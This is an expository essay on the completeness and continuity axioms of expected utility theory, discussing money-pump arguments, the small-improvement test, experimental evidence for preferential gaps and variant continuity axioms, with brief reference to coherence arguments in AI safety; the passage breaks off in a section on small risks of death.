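# Completeness and Continuity in Expected Utility Theory and Money-Pump Arguments

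## Preferences, lotteries and money pumps

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational preference between options whose results are uncertain. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, called axioms, ranks options as if by this calculation, even if they never think about utilities.

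Two of the axioms, completeness and continuity, often go undiscussed. Roughly, completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, and continuity means that no option is infinitely better or worse than another. Some writers on decision theory and AI safety claim that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility. That claim is false if an agent can violate either axiom and still be safe from exploitation.

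### Outcomes, prospects and preferences

A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares how they came by a holiday, "a week in Bangkok" is not a final outcome, because it leaves out how they got it. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a sure prospect has only one possible outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, uses these definitions.

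XpY is the prospect that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. X and Y may themselves be lotteries. If X is a coin flip for a bicycle, Y is nothing and p = 1/2, then XpY gives a one-in-four chance of a bicycle. The theory treats it as the same prospect as a single draw with that chance, regardless of how many coin flips are involved.

The basic attitude is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Three other relations are defined in terms of it.

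- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y, but not Y ≽ X.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.
- Preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.

Indifference is a tie. Across a gap there is no ranking at all, not even a tie.

### The four axioms and the theorem

For all prospects X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every probability p above 0 and below 1.
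- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ for some probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1.

Authors word the axioms differently, and for continuity the differences matter. Independence is perhaps the least obvious of the four axioms at first sight. Under independence, mixing the same third prospect into each of two prospects, with the same probability, should not change their ranking.

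Let X(o) be the probability of outcome o in prospect X and, for a utility function u, let EU(X) be the sum of X(o) · u(o) over all outcomes. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over prospects with finitely many possible outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). A single violation of any axiom therefore shows that no such function exists.

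The utility function is unique only up to the choice of zero point and scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5, Bangkok must be 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences. Squaring the first set of numbers would keep the three cities in order but put Bangkok at 9/16, below the lottery's 3/4, so the numbers would no longer represent the indifference. Ratios of differences are therefore meaningful (the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff), but "twice as good" is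 not, and neither is a comparison between one person's utilities and another's.

The theorem assumes the axioms, so it gives no reason to have preferences that satisfy them. Someone who finds one of the four axioms unconvincing will want an argument for it, which a money-pump argument is meant to provide.

### The money pump

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the oldest example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a university has offered a candidate contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because each offers more prestige for only slightly less money, but prefers C to A because C pays so much more. These preferences form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

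The dean hints that C might be available, and the candidate pays him $20 to trade A for C. The candidate then pays $20 to trade C for B, and another $20 to trade B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean is about to offer C again.

For the story to work, the candidate must be willing to pay. Let A⁻ be a souring of A, which is the same prospect made certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, here by $20. (A sweetening, A⁺, is the reverse.) Gustafsson assumes that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers some souring of X to Y. This assumption, called souring continuity, differs from the continuity axiom, which concerns small probabilities rather than small payments. Without souring continuity, an agent could keep cyclic preferences and escape the pump by never paying for anything.

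Money only stands in for something the agent values. Schwarz explains in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that cyclic preferences are a problem because they lead to a dominated strategy, one that leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy would have.

The dean's version is a weak argument, though, because the candidate does not foresee the second and third offers, and losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality. Suppose instead that the dean announces the whole schedule beforehand. For simplicity, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, attach a payment only to the last trade. The dean offers a free swap from A to C, then a free swap from C to B, and then a swap from B to A⁻. Any refusal ends the meeting.

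A candidate with foresight can use backward induction, predicting their later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. At the third offer, they would take A⁻ over B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A⁻, and they prefer C, so they would refuse it and keep C. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to C, which they prefer to A. The pump fails because they accept the first offer, refuse the second, and leave with the assistant professorship, having paid nothing.

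### The upfront version

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz repair it by reversing the order, so that accepting an offer ends the meeting and refusing one leads to the next offer. The candidate still starts with A and knows everything in advance.

| Choice point | Accept and stop with | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ (keep the full professorship, pay $20) | B, by way of point 2 | A⁻, since A⁻ ≻ B |
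| 2 | B | C, by way of point 3 | B, since B ≻ C |
| 3 | C | A | C, since C ≻ A |

The table should be read from the bottom. At the last point, the candidate would swap A for C. Continuing past point 2 therefore means ending with C, and they would rather have B. Continuing past point 1 means ending with B, and they would rather pay the $20. So they pay immediately for a contract they could have had for free by refusing three times. This pump works because the candidate looks ahead, which protected them from the earlier pump.

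The sum an agent with cyclic preferences pays can be large. If each preference in the cycle still holds when the preferred option costs one cent more, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series of offers, each costing one cent more than the next, until the first offer is to keep A for just over $1,000,000, which the agent accepts.

Rabinowicz had already found a pump that works against agents who use backward induction, in which the exploiter repeats any offer the agent turns down. But the agent must trust that they will choose rationally even at points they could reach only by an irrational move, and someone who has just moved irrationally may have reason to doubt this. The upfront pump requires less trust. Every recommended move ends the problem, so the argument never depends on what the agent would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing at point 1 were rational. The agent would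 then still be rational at point 2, and know it. If refusing there were also rational, they would reach point 3 and take C, having passed up B, which they prefer. That is a contradiction, so they must take B at point 2. But then, by refusing at point 1, they passed up A⁻ for B, although they prefer A⁻, so refusing at point 1 cannot be rational either.

Gustafsson criticises the candidate's preferences but agrees with the possible objection that their choice is not wrong. At point 1 they cannot make their later self keep A, so A for free is unavailable and A⁻ is the best they can get. Only their preferences put A out of reach. Someone with the same offers and the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C would refuse all three and keep A.

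### Decision-tree separability

At point 3 the calculation involved only C and A, the two contracts still available. The candidate had turned down A⁻ and B earlier, but this made no difference. This reasoning assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Gustafsson takes the principle from the philosopher Edward McClennen, and almost everything in the money-pump literature depends on it.

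Suppose an agent rejects it. They could plan to refuse all three offers, and at point 3 keep A because that was the plan, although they prefer C. Such an agent is resolute, and no version of the pump above takes any money from them. Gustafsson replies that at point 3 the agent would be choosing against their own preference, all things considered, for the sake of a plan that no longer gets them anything they want. This reply seems to me strong against cyclic preferences, since the resolute agent has to turn down an option they prefer. Its strength is much less clear when the agent has no preference between the two remaining options, as is normal for an agent with preferential gaps.

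Another reply to the money-pump argument is to redescribe the outcomes. Perhaps the candidate prefers A⁻ to B, but prefers B to "A⁻ when I could have had A for nothing". But if an outcome's description may include anything, no sequence of choices can count against any axiom, because a finer description can always reconcile the choices with the axiom. Gustafsson therefore distinguishes two outcomes only if rationality permits an agent not to be indifferent between them, and argues that rationality does not permit caring about a lost opportunity for its own sake. This is a substantive view about what people may reasonably care about, which a purely formal theory of rationality would not include.

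Even if all this is granted, the money pump does not fully establish transitivity because, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If A, B and C are one, two and three lumps, then A ∼ B, B ∼ C and C ≻ A, which violates transitivity. Yet this drinker has no reason to accept the first upfront offer, since refusing leads to B or C, and both are at least as good as A. Extending the argument to such preferences requires further assumptions.

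### Three kinds of claim

A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is an example, and it does not involve trades, exploiters or losses. Writers on AI safety had cited various results for the claim that agents who do not maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley (2023) examined these results in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none of them establishes the claim. Most do not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

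In a money-pump argument, an agent that violates an axiom ends up with a loss. The argument needs premises that a theorem about utility functions does not. The upfront pump needs foresight, separability and souring continuity. It also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and that one possible situation of this kind is enough to show that the preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation is. Gustafsson defends the last premise on the ground that whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck. That defence may be enough for a claim about rationality, but it is less obviously enough for a prediction that advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms, which is the conclusion sought in the work Thornley criticises.

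One commenter on Thornley's essay objected that a money-pump theorem is easy to produce, and gave an example. Suppose an agent has a definite sum it would pay to switch from any world to any other. If nobody can profit by leading the agent through a series of switches back to the world where it started, then an agent that pays to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, must demand payment to return to the first. The theorem holds, but Thornley answered that it rules out only cycles. The commenter had already conceded that it assumes completeness, since it assumes the agent has a number for every pair of worlds.

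Conversely, an immunity result shows that an agent who satisfies the axioms never suffers the loss. The clearest examples concern degrees of belief. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla proves that agents who depart from Kolmogorov conditionalization, a rule for revising beliefs, face a sure loss and that agents who follow it do not. Both results are needed to show that the rule is the only safe one.

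Results showing that expected utility maximisers are immune to money pumps also depend on assumptions. Suppose an agent receives an endless series of offers, each adding to its winnings. It may stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all its winnings and pay a little extra. An expected utility maximiser that judges each offer separately never stops, and so loses money. Gustafsson shows that rationality cannot require an agent using backward induction to accept every offer, because accepting the first would then amount to choosing a small loss over keeping what it started with. To show that rationality does not even permit accepting every offer, he needs a stronger rule, which forbids an option if rational later choices could lead from it to something worse than anything the alternative could lead to. The immunity result holds if a loss means paying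 for what one could have kept, but it fails if missing a benefit also counts as a loss, because the agent passes up a sure gain wherever it stops.

Inferring that an agent maximises expected utility from the fact that nobody can exploit it requires a money-pump argument against violations of each of the four axioms, together with the representation theorem. Proving that expected utility maximisers are immune does not help, because other agents may be immune too. Proving that agents who violate an axiom are immune would defeat the money-pump argument against that violation, at least for the decision problems the proof covers. The case for completeness, like the case for continuity, therefore depends on which of these three kinds of result an author has established, and on what they assumed about foresight, separability and the remaining axioms to get it.

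## What completeness requires and how to test for it

Completeness requires an agent to rank every pair of prospects, if only as a tie. This includes pairs the agent will never have to choose between, so any preferential gap violates the axiom.

In a single choice, a preferential gap looks just like indifference, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option and may take either. Gustafsson imagines replacing every indifference with a gap in a set of preferences that satisfies expected utility theory. The new preferences violate completeness, but they are no easier to exploit than the old ones, and the two sets are equivalent for practical purposes. Completeness matters only if a gap differs from indifference in some way that a single choice does not reveal.

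Indifference and a preferential gap differ in how the agent responds to small changes. Someone indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange will probably still be unable to compare them if the apple comes with a penny. Gustafsson includes this resistance to small changes in his definition of a gap. If X ∥ Y, the gap survives some souring of X or some souring of Y. He then makes the substantive assumption that, in a rational agent, a gap that survives a souring of one option also survives some souring of the other. He argues that a gap reflects perplexity about the comparison, and that perplexity should work the same way in both directions.

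Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use strict preference alone to distinguish indifference from noncomparability, without mentioning small changes. Two prospects are indifferent if exactly the same prospects are strictly preferred to each. They are noncomparable if neither is strictly preferred to the other and they are not indifferent, which means that some third prospect is strictly preferred to one of them but not to the other. One can therefore test for incompleteness by looking for such a third prospect.

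### The small-improvement test

The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A woman could have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B). She has thought about it for a long time and prefers neither. To test whether she is indifferent, we can add a third option, A⁺, the same legal career with a slightly higher salary. She prefers A⁺ to A. If A ∼ B, transitivity gives A⁺ ≻ B, so she should prefer the better-paid legal career to the clarinet. If she does not, she was not indifferent between A and B. Since she also preferred neither, A ∥ B.

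The test assumes that she reports her preferences correctly, that they stay the same from one question to the next, and that they satisfy a form of transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove that the inference to A ∥ B is valid if and only if, for her preferences over the three options, X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z together imply X ≻ Z. The full transitivity axiom implies this condition.

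They also show that the third option can be a slightly worse legal career, A⁻, instead of an improvement. If she prefers A to A⁻ but does not prefer B to A⁻, she again has a gap between A and B, provided that X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z together imply X ≻ Z. The third option can even be one she likes exactly as much as one of the first two. In their example, a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally. She has no preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but prefers the second concert to the opera because Dylan sang a particular song that night. If indifference is transitive, she cannot have been indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

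Without transitivity, the test can indicate gaps that do not exist. For the coffee drinker with intransitive tastes, three lumps of sugar are an improvement on one, but the drinker does not prefer three to two. The test therefore indicates a gap between one lump and two, although the drinker is by hypothesis indifferent between them.

The careers example can also be explained without incompleteness. As van Hees and colleagues point out, the woman's answers are consistent with A⁺ ≻ A, A ∼ B and A⁺ ∼ B. This ranking is complete but not transitive. It has no cycle of strict preferences, so she always has an option at least as good as every other. Her answers therefore show only that her preferences are not both complete and transitive. Expected utility theory requires both, so her answers count against it as a description of her preferences either way. To show that she is irrational, however,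 one has to know which axiom she violates, because the money-pump arguments for the two axioms differ.

A condition weaker than transitivity supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose her preferences satisfy only Suzumura consistency, which means that if a chain of weak preferences leads from X down to Y, she does not strictly prefer Y to X. Van Hees and colleagues prove that there is then a gap between at least two of the three options, though perhaps not between A and B. For example, she might be indifferent between the original careers but unable to rank the better-paid legal career against the clarinet.

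Suzumura consistency rules out every cycle that contains a strict preference, and they take it to rule out money pumps as well. They conclude that an agent who gives these answers may have a problem with rational choice only if her ranking is complete. This holds for pumps that exploit a cycle, but not for Gustafsson's pump against incomplete preferences, which starts from A ≻ A⁻ with neither ranked against B. Those preferences contain no cycle.

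The transitivity assumption is fairly safe in an argument about what a rational agent may prefer, since most critics of completeness accept transitivity, but it is less safe in an experiment. *Ever since Ellsberg (2026)* reports that incompleteness and intransitivity occurred together in its data on choice under uncertainty, whereas the established models drop only one of the two axioms. When a real person fails the small-improvement test, either incompleteness or intransitivity may be responsible.

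### Incomparability, parity or indeterminacy

Even if transitivity holds and the woman's answers are sincere, philosophers disagree about what her answers show. Raz, who was writing more about the value of the careers than about preferences, concludes that the two careers cannot be compared. Ruth Chang thinks they can. In her view, the careers stand in a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls parity. This view is attractive partly because a choice between incomparable options seems to lack a rational justification, whereas parity is at least a comparison on which to base one.

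It makes no difference to the axiom which of them is right. If two careers are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other, so an agent who sees them as on a par has a gap as defined here.

The reading that would save completeness treats the case as one of vagueness. John Broome has defended it for comparisons of value. Just as there may be no fact about exactly how few hairs make a man bald, there may be no fact about exactly how much weight the woman gives to income against music. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that law scores 8 for income and 3 for music, the clarinet scores 3 and 8, and the better-paid legal career scores 9 and 3. Three weights on income, with the remainder on music, give these totals:

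| Weight on income | Law (A) | Law with raise (A⁺) | Clarinet (B) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | B ≻ A⁺ ≻ A |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | A⁺ ≻ A ∼ B |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 | A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B |

If she ranks one option at least as high as another only when it scores at least as high on all three weights, then A⁺ ≻ A and the clarinet is unranked against both legal careers, so her preferences are incomplete. But perhaps she has one of these three rankings and it is indeterminate which. Each ranking is complete, so it is true that she ranks A at least as high as B or B at least as high as A, even though there is no fact about which. The small-improvement test then doesn't apply, because it requires that she prefer neither A nor B to the other and that she not prefer A⁺ to B, and no row of the table meets both conditions.

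The two readings use the same numbers and predict much the same hesitation, so it is hard to see how we could choose between them from her answers alone. The choice still matters for the money-pump argument for transitivity. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that this argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete but may be indeterminate.

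### Three meanings of "preference"

How much completeness requires also depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preference with choice, so that preferring X to Y means choosing X when both are available. On this view completeness is almost trivial, because an agent who must take one of two options will take one. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains why choice data don't reveal gaps in preference. A person who cannot rank two options must still choose, and whichever they choose, someone with complete preferences could have chosen it too.

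*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses a definition on which completeness requires only that a person's choices not change over time or with irrelevant circumstances. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice repeatedly often choose differently. But the paper concedes that this may not be enough to reject the axiom, since someone could have complete preferences and occasionally depart from them at random.

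Gustafsson proposes a psychological account of preference, on which having a preference between X and Y means being disposed to arrive at a certain mental ranking if one compared them. He offers this as a reply to the objection that no finite mind could hold an opinion on every possible pair. A pocket calculator can add numbers without storing every sum, because it has a small procedure that produces each sum on request. Similarly, an agent can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair, as long as it is disposed to produce one when it compares them.

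This is a good reply to the worry about storage, but a weaker one to the case of the would-be clarinettist, who has already made the comparison, perhaps for months, without arriving at a ranking. On the dispositional meaning, completeness requires a procedure that always returns an answer, which she lacks.

Preference can also mean a judgement that one option is better for one's purposes, or that the two are equally good. This is close to what von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind when they described an individual who, for any two imagined events, "possesses a clear intuition of preference". They granted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who lack such an intuition. Completeness is most demanding on this reading because it requires a judgement about every pair. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that failing to reach a judgement is not a sign of irrationality.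 When two goods provide different kinds of benefit, a person may have several conflicting views about how to trade them off.

In a medical example from Karni and Vierø, one treatment is expected to add 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality, and another 15 years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so a patient who accepts that formula would prefer the first. A patient with no view about the right formula may have no ranking either, and it is not obvious what mistake they have made.

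Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how much of utility theory survives without completeness, which he thought was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He wrote that completeness, like other axioms, is inaccurate as a description of real life, "but unlike them, we find it ..." as a norm. The psychology paper *Choices without preferences* (2025) takes a similar view and uses incomplete preferences to give a rational account of habits such as sticking with the status quo. Gustafsson disagrees and accepts completeness as a norm, but he relies on a money-pump argument to establish it rather than claiming that it is self-evident.

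### Do people have gaps?

Forced choices hide gaps in people's preferences, so experimenters let subjects postpone the decision, leave it to chance, or say that they do not know.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested for gaps in preferences by letting subjects postpone a choice between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They recruited subjects for two sessions, and subjects could either wait or commit at once for a small bonus. Like the raise in the career example, the bonus should be enough to make an indifferent person commit, since waiting gains them nothing, but it may not be enough for someone with a gap. So the experimenters treated waiting in spite of the bonus as a strict preference for waiting, and that preference as a sign of a gap.

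Their measure of incompleteness, as Karni and Vierø describe it, is the width of the range of sure amounts that the subject cannot rank against the lottery, divided by the difference between the lottery's two prizes. If a lottery pays €20 or nothing and a subject cannot rank it against any sure amount from €7 to €10, the measure is 3/20. The measure was significantly above zero across subjects and stayed stable as the lotteries became riskier.

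Unlike plain choice, deferral reveals a willingness to pay to postpone a decision. It is less certain that this willingness reveals a gap in the subject's preferences. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the inference requires a link between gaps and a taste for flexibility. A subject with complete preferences might wait because they expect to know more about their finances by the second session.

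Cettolin and Riedl instead let subjects leave the choice to chance. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other held 100 in known proportions, which varied over 21 choices from all red to all black in steps of five balls. A ball of the subject's own colour drawn from the chosen urn paid €15, and nothing otherwise. In each choice, subjects could pick an urn or tick a box stating that they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

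Someone who gives the unknown urn a definite chance of winning can be indifferent at most once, at the step where the known urn offers exactly that chance. But suppose a subject who bets on red will say only that the unknown urn's chance is between 40 and 60 per cent. The subject then does not rank known urns with 45, 50 or 55 red balls against it. This amounts to a small-improvement test, because five more red balls clearly improve the known urn, yet the subject still does not prefer it to the unknown one.

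About half of the subjects chose the random device more than once. Hardly anyone did in a companion experiment where the alternative to the risky urn was a sure payment. Carelessness and intransitive indifference are therefore unlikely explanations, since either should have had the same effect there.

A better rival explanation is that some people like to randomise. When the odds are unknown, tossing a coin to choose between the urns can serve as a hedge, and a person with complete preferences may strictly prefer the coin to either urn. Cettolin and Riedl, in the published version of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), ran a second experiment to separate hedging from incompleteness. As Karni and Vierø explain it, a person who wanted the hedge should be willing to pay a little for it, so someone who repeatedly chose the coin but would not always pay to keep it behaves as if their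 preferences have a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise the conclusion as being that incompleteness explains some of the randomising and a taste for randomising explains the rest. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, also find indifference, hedging and incompleteness behind deliberate randomising, and report many choices that even flexible models of complete preferences cannot accommodate.

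Nielsen and Rigotti asked people more directly. Their 639 online subjects compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. Each subject compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. For each pair, they could rank one gamble higher, rank both exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, the experimenters estimated each person's preferences from their answers, excluding the "don't know" answers, and paid out a gamble they predicted from this estimate that the person would like. In another part of the experiment, the same subjects had to pick one gamble from each of the same pairs.

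Of these subjects, 39 per cent said at least once that they did not know, but they did so only 3.3 times out of 50 on average. Such answers made up about 3 per cent of all comparisons.

These subjects distinguished "don't know" from indifference. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93 per cent reported indifference and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. They reported indifference more often when the gambles had similar payoffs, and answered "don't know" more often when the gambles were far apart. In a separate group, who saw some comparisons with missing or needlessly complicated payoffs, 76 per cent answered "don't know" at least once.

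Nielsen and Rigotti also report a much larger figure, 98 per cent of subjects with incomplete preferences, when they count reversals as indirect evidence of a gap. A subject reverses by ranking one gamble higher when free not to answer and then picking the other when forced to choose. The 98 per cent figure deserves little weight, because each subject stated roughly 45 strict preferences. An independent error rate of only 5 per cent would make about nine in ten subjects reverse at least once, and the actual reversal rate was 14 per cent. Better evidence is that the questions on which some subjects reversed were largely the ones on which others said they did not know, with a correlation of about 0.8 for each reference gamble. But this could also arise if both responses are common when two gambles are nearly equal in value. Adding a small bonus to one gamble in those pairs would help to tell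 a near-tie from a gap.

The experiments give conflicting evidence about where gaps come from. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, the signs of incompleteness nearly vanished when all the odds were known, which suggests that imprecise beliefs were the source. Nielsen and Rigotti told two further groups the exact probabilities, and 37 per cent still said at least once that they did not know, compared with 39 per cent of the earlier subjects. They conclude that the main source is imprecise tastes, such as uncertainty about how much risk one wants to bear. Subjects in the two studies had different ways of expressing a gap, which may matter a good deal. In Nielsen and Rigotti's survey of earlier work, the share of people who show some indecision or imprecision ranges from about 10 to 87 per cent, depending on the method.

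Another weakness of a "don't know" answer as evidence of incompleteness is that someone may have a complete ranking and be unsure what it is. If preference is dispositional, as Gustafsson uses the term, the answer would not show a gap in the subject's preferences, because a subject who gives up after ten seconds might have reached a ranking after ten minutes. The answer would show a gap if a preference is a judgement the subject has already made.

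Another approach is to test which theory best fits all of a person's choices together. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) let subjects select several items from a menu and, in one treatment, avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Each subject made 50 decisions. Maximising a utility function best explained the choices of 33 per cent of subjects, and maximising an incomplete preference best explained those of 22 per cent. Neither theory fit the choices of the remaining subjects, about 45 per cent, well.

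Such comparisons are difficult because each choice carries less information when preferences may be incomplete. Choosing X when Y was available shows that X ≽ Y if preferences are complete, but if they may be incomplete, it shows only that the agent does not prefer Y to X. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) prove that when the analyst cannot decide which menus people choose from, checking whether their choices fit some incomplete preference is computationally hard and may require an infinite amount of data.

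## What continuity requires and which version to use

Continuity is about how a ranking responds when probabilities change slightly. Several different axioms go by that name. They are equivalent for an agent who satisfies the rest of expected utility theory, but any other agent, including one with preferential gaps, can satisfy one of them and violate another.

### The Archimedean form

The four axioms of expected utility theory include the Archimedean form of continuity. Suppose that X ≻ Y ≻ Z, and that the agent has Y and can gamble on getting X at the risk of ending up with Z. The axiom requires the agent to prefer some gamble XpZ, with p below 1, to Y, so Z cannot be so bad that the slightest risk of it outweighs the improvement from Y to X. It also requires the agent to prefer Y to some gamble XqZ, with q above 0, so X cannot be so good that the slightest chance of it justifies giving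 up Y.

Gustafsson illustrates a violation with an example that goes back to the economist Armen Alchian. Let X be two candy bars, Y one candy bar and Z sudden death. The agent compares the chances of survival first and considers the expected number of bars only if those chances are equal. With p = 0.99, the gamble XpZ offers 1.98 bars on average, but the agent keeps the one bar because a 99 per cent chance of survival is worse than certainty. The same reasoning gives Y ≻ XpZ for every p below 1, however close to 1, so the first demand fails.

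An expected utility maximiser cannot have these preferences. If death has a utility of 0, one bar 1 and two bars 1 + ε, for some ε > 0, however small, then the gamble has an expected utility of p(1 + ε). This is more than 1 whenever p is above 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.001, the agent accepts any risk of death below 1 in 1,001. A smaller ε makes the agent more cautious, but there is always some risk they would take for the second bar.

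The second requirement fails for someone who would stake a comfortable life on any chance of eternal bliss, however slim. Gustafsson shows that an agent who satisfies the other three axioms can violate continuity only by refusing the gamble at every probability or by accepting it at every probability. If Y ∼ XpZ for some p, then by independence, raising the chance of X makes the gamble better and lowering it makes the gamble worse. By transitivity, the better gamble is preferred to Y and Y is preferred to the worse one, so continuity holds.

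For such an agent, it is enough that Y ∼ XpZ for some probability p. Philosophers who write about unacceptable risks usually state continuity this way.

### The closed-set form

I. N. Herstein and John Milnor proposed another version of continuity in 1953. It requires that, for all X, Y and Z, the set of probabilities p for which XpZ ≽ Y and the set for which Y ≽ XpZ are both closed. This means that if a ranking holds at probabilities as close as we like to some value, it must also hold at that value. The survival-first agent violates this version too, because they rank one bar at least as high as the gamble for every p below 1, but not at p = 1, where the gamble gives two bars for certain.

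As Gustafsson notes, this version is stronger than the Archimedean one for agents with complete and transitive preferences. To show that it implies the first Archimedean requirement, suppose that X ≻ Y ≻ Z but no p below 1 gives XpZ ≻ Y. By completeness, Y ≽ XpZ for every p below 1. The set of p for which Y ≽ XpZ is closed, so it also contains p = 1. Then Y ≽ X, which contradicts X ≻ Y. The same argument at p = 0 gives the second requirement.

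The converse fails, since preferences can satisfy the Archimedean axiom but violate the closed-set form. For example, a patient might care only whether a treatment has at least a 50 per cent chance of curing them. They rank all treatments that meet this threshold equally, and all others equally but lower. These preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy the Archimedean axiom trivially, because there are only two levels of preference, so no three prospects satisfy X ≻ Y ≻ Z. But they violate the closed-set form, because the patient ranks certain failure as high as a treatment with any chance of success below 1/2, and lower than one with a chance of exactly 1/2.

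The patient also violates independence, since they prefer a certain cure to certain failure but do not prefer a 30 per cent chance of a cure to no chance. They had to violate one of the other three axioms, because together with those axioms the Archimedean form yields a utility function, and the expected utility of XpZ is then p · u(X) + (1 − p) · u(Z). This is linear in p, so it cannot jump. For an agent who satisfies the other three axioms, it therefore makes no difference which version we use.

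The choice of version matters for an agent with preferential gaps. Suppose someone scores careers for income and for music, and ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if its expected score is at least as high on both scales. Let X score 2 for income and 1 for music, Y score 1 and 1, and Z score 0 and 0. Then X ≻ Y ≻ Z. The gamble XpZ has expected scores of 2p for income and p for music, so for every p below 1 it is worse than Y for music and is not preferred to Y. The Archimedean axiom therefore fails, although every score is finite. The closed-set form holds, because XpZ ≽ Y only at p = 1 and Y ≽ XpZ exactly when p is at most 1/2, and both sets of probabilities are closed.

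The opposite can happen with a stricter rule. Suppose the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when it scores higher on both scales, and is indifferent exactly when the scores are the same. Small enough changes in probability never reverse such a preference, so the Archimedean axiom holds. But now let X score 2 and 3, with Y and Z as before. The agent prefers XpZ to Y for every p above 1/2 but cannot rank them at 1/2, where the gamble scores 1 and 1.5, so the set of probabilities at which the agent finds XpZ at least as good as Y is not closed.

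If preferences are complete, the Archimedean form is the natural one for asking whether anything is infinitely better or worse than anything else. When preferences may be incomplete, the closed-set form is usually better. Under the Archimedean form, the first career-chooser counts as violating two axioms, even though they depart from expected utility theory only by not trading income off against music.

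### Small risks of death

The usual defence of continuity is that people accept tiny risks of death for small gains all the time. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, give the examples of crossing a busy street to hunt for a bargain and not bothering with a seat belt. Anyone who crosses the street seems to treat some probability of death as low enough to make the gamble worth taking.

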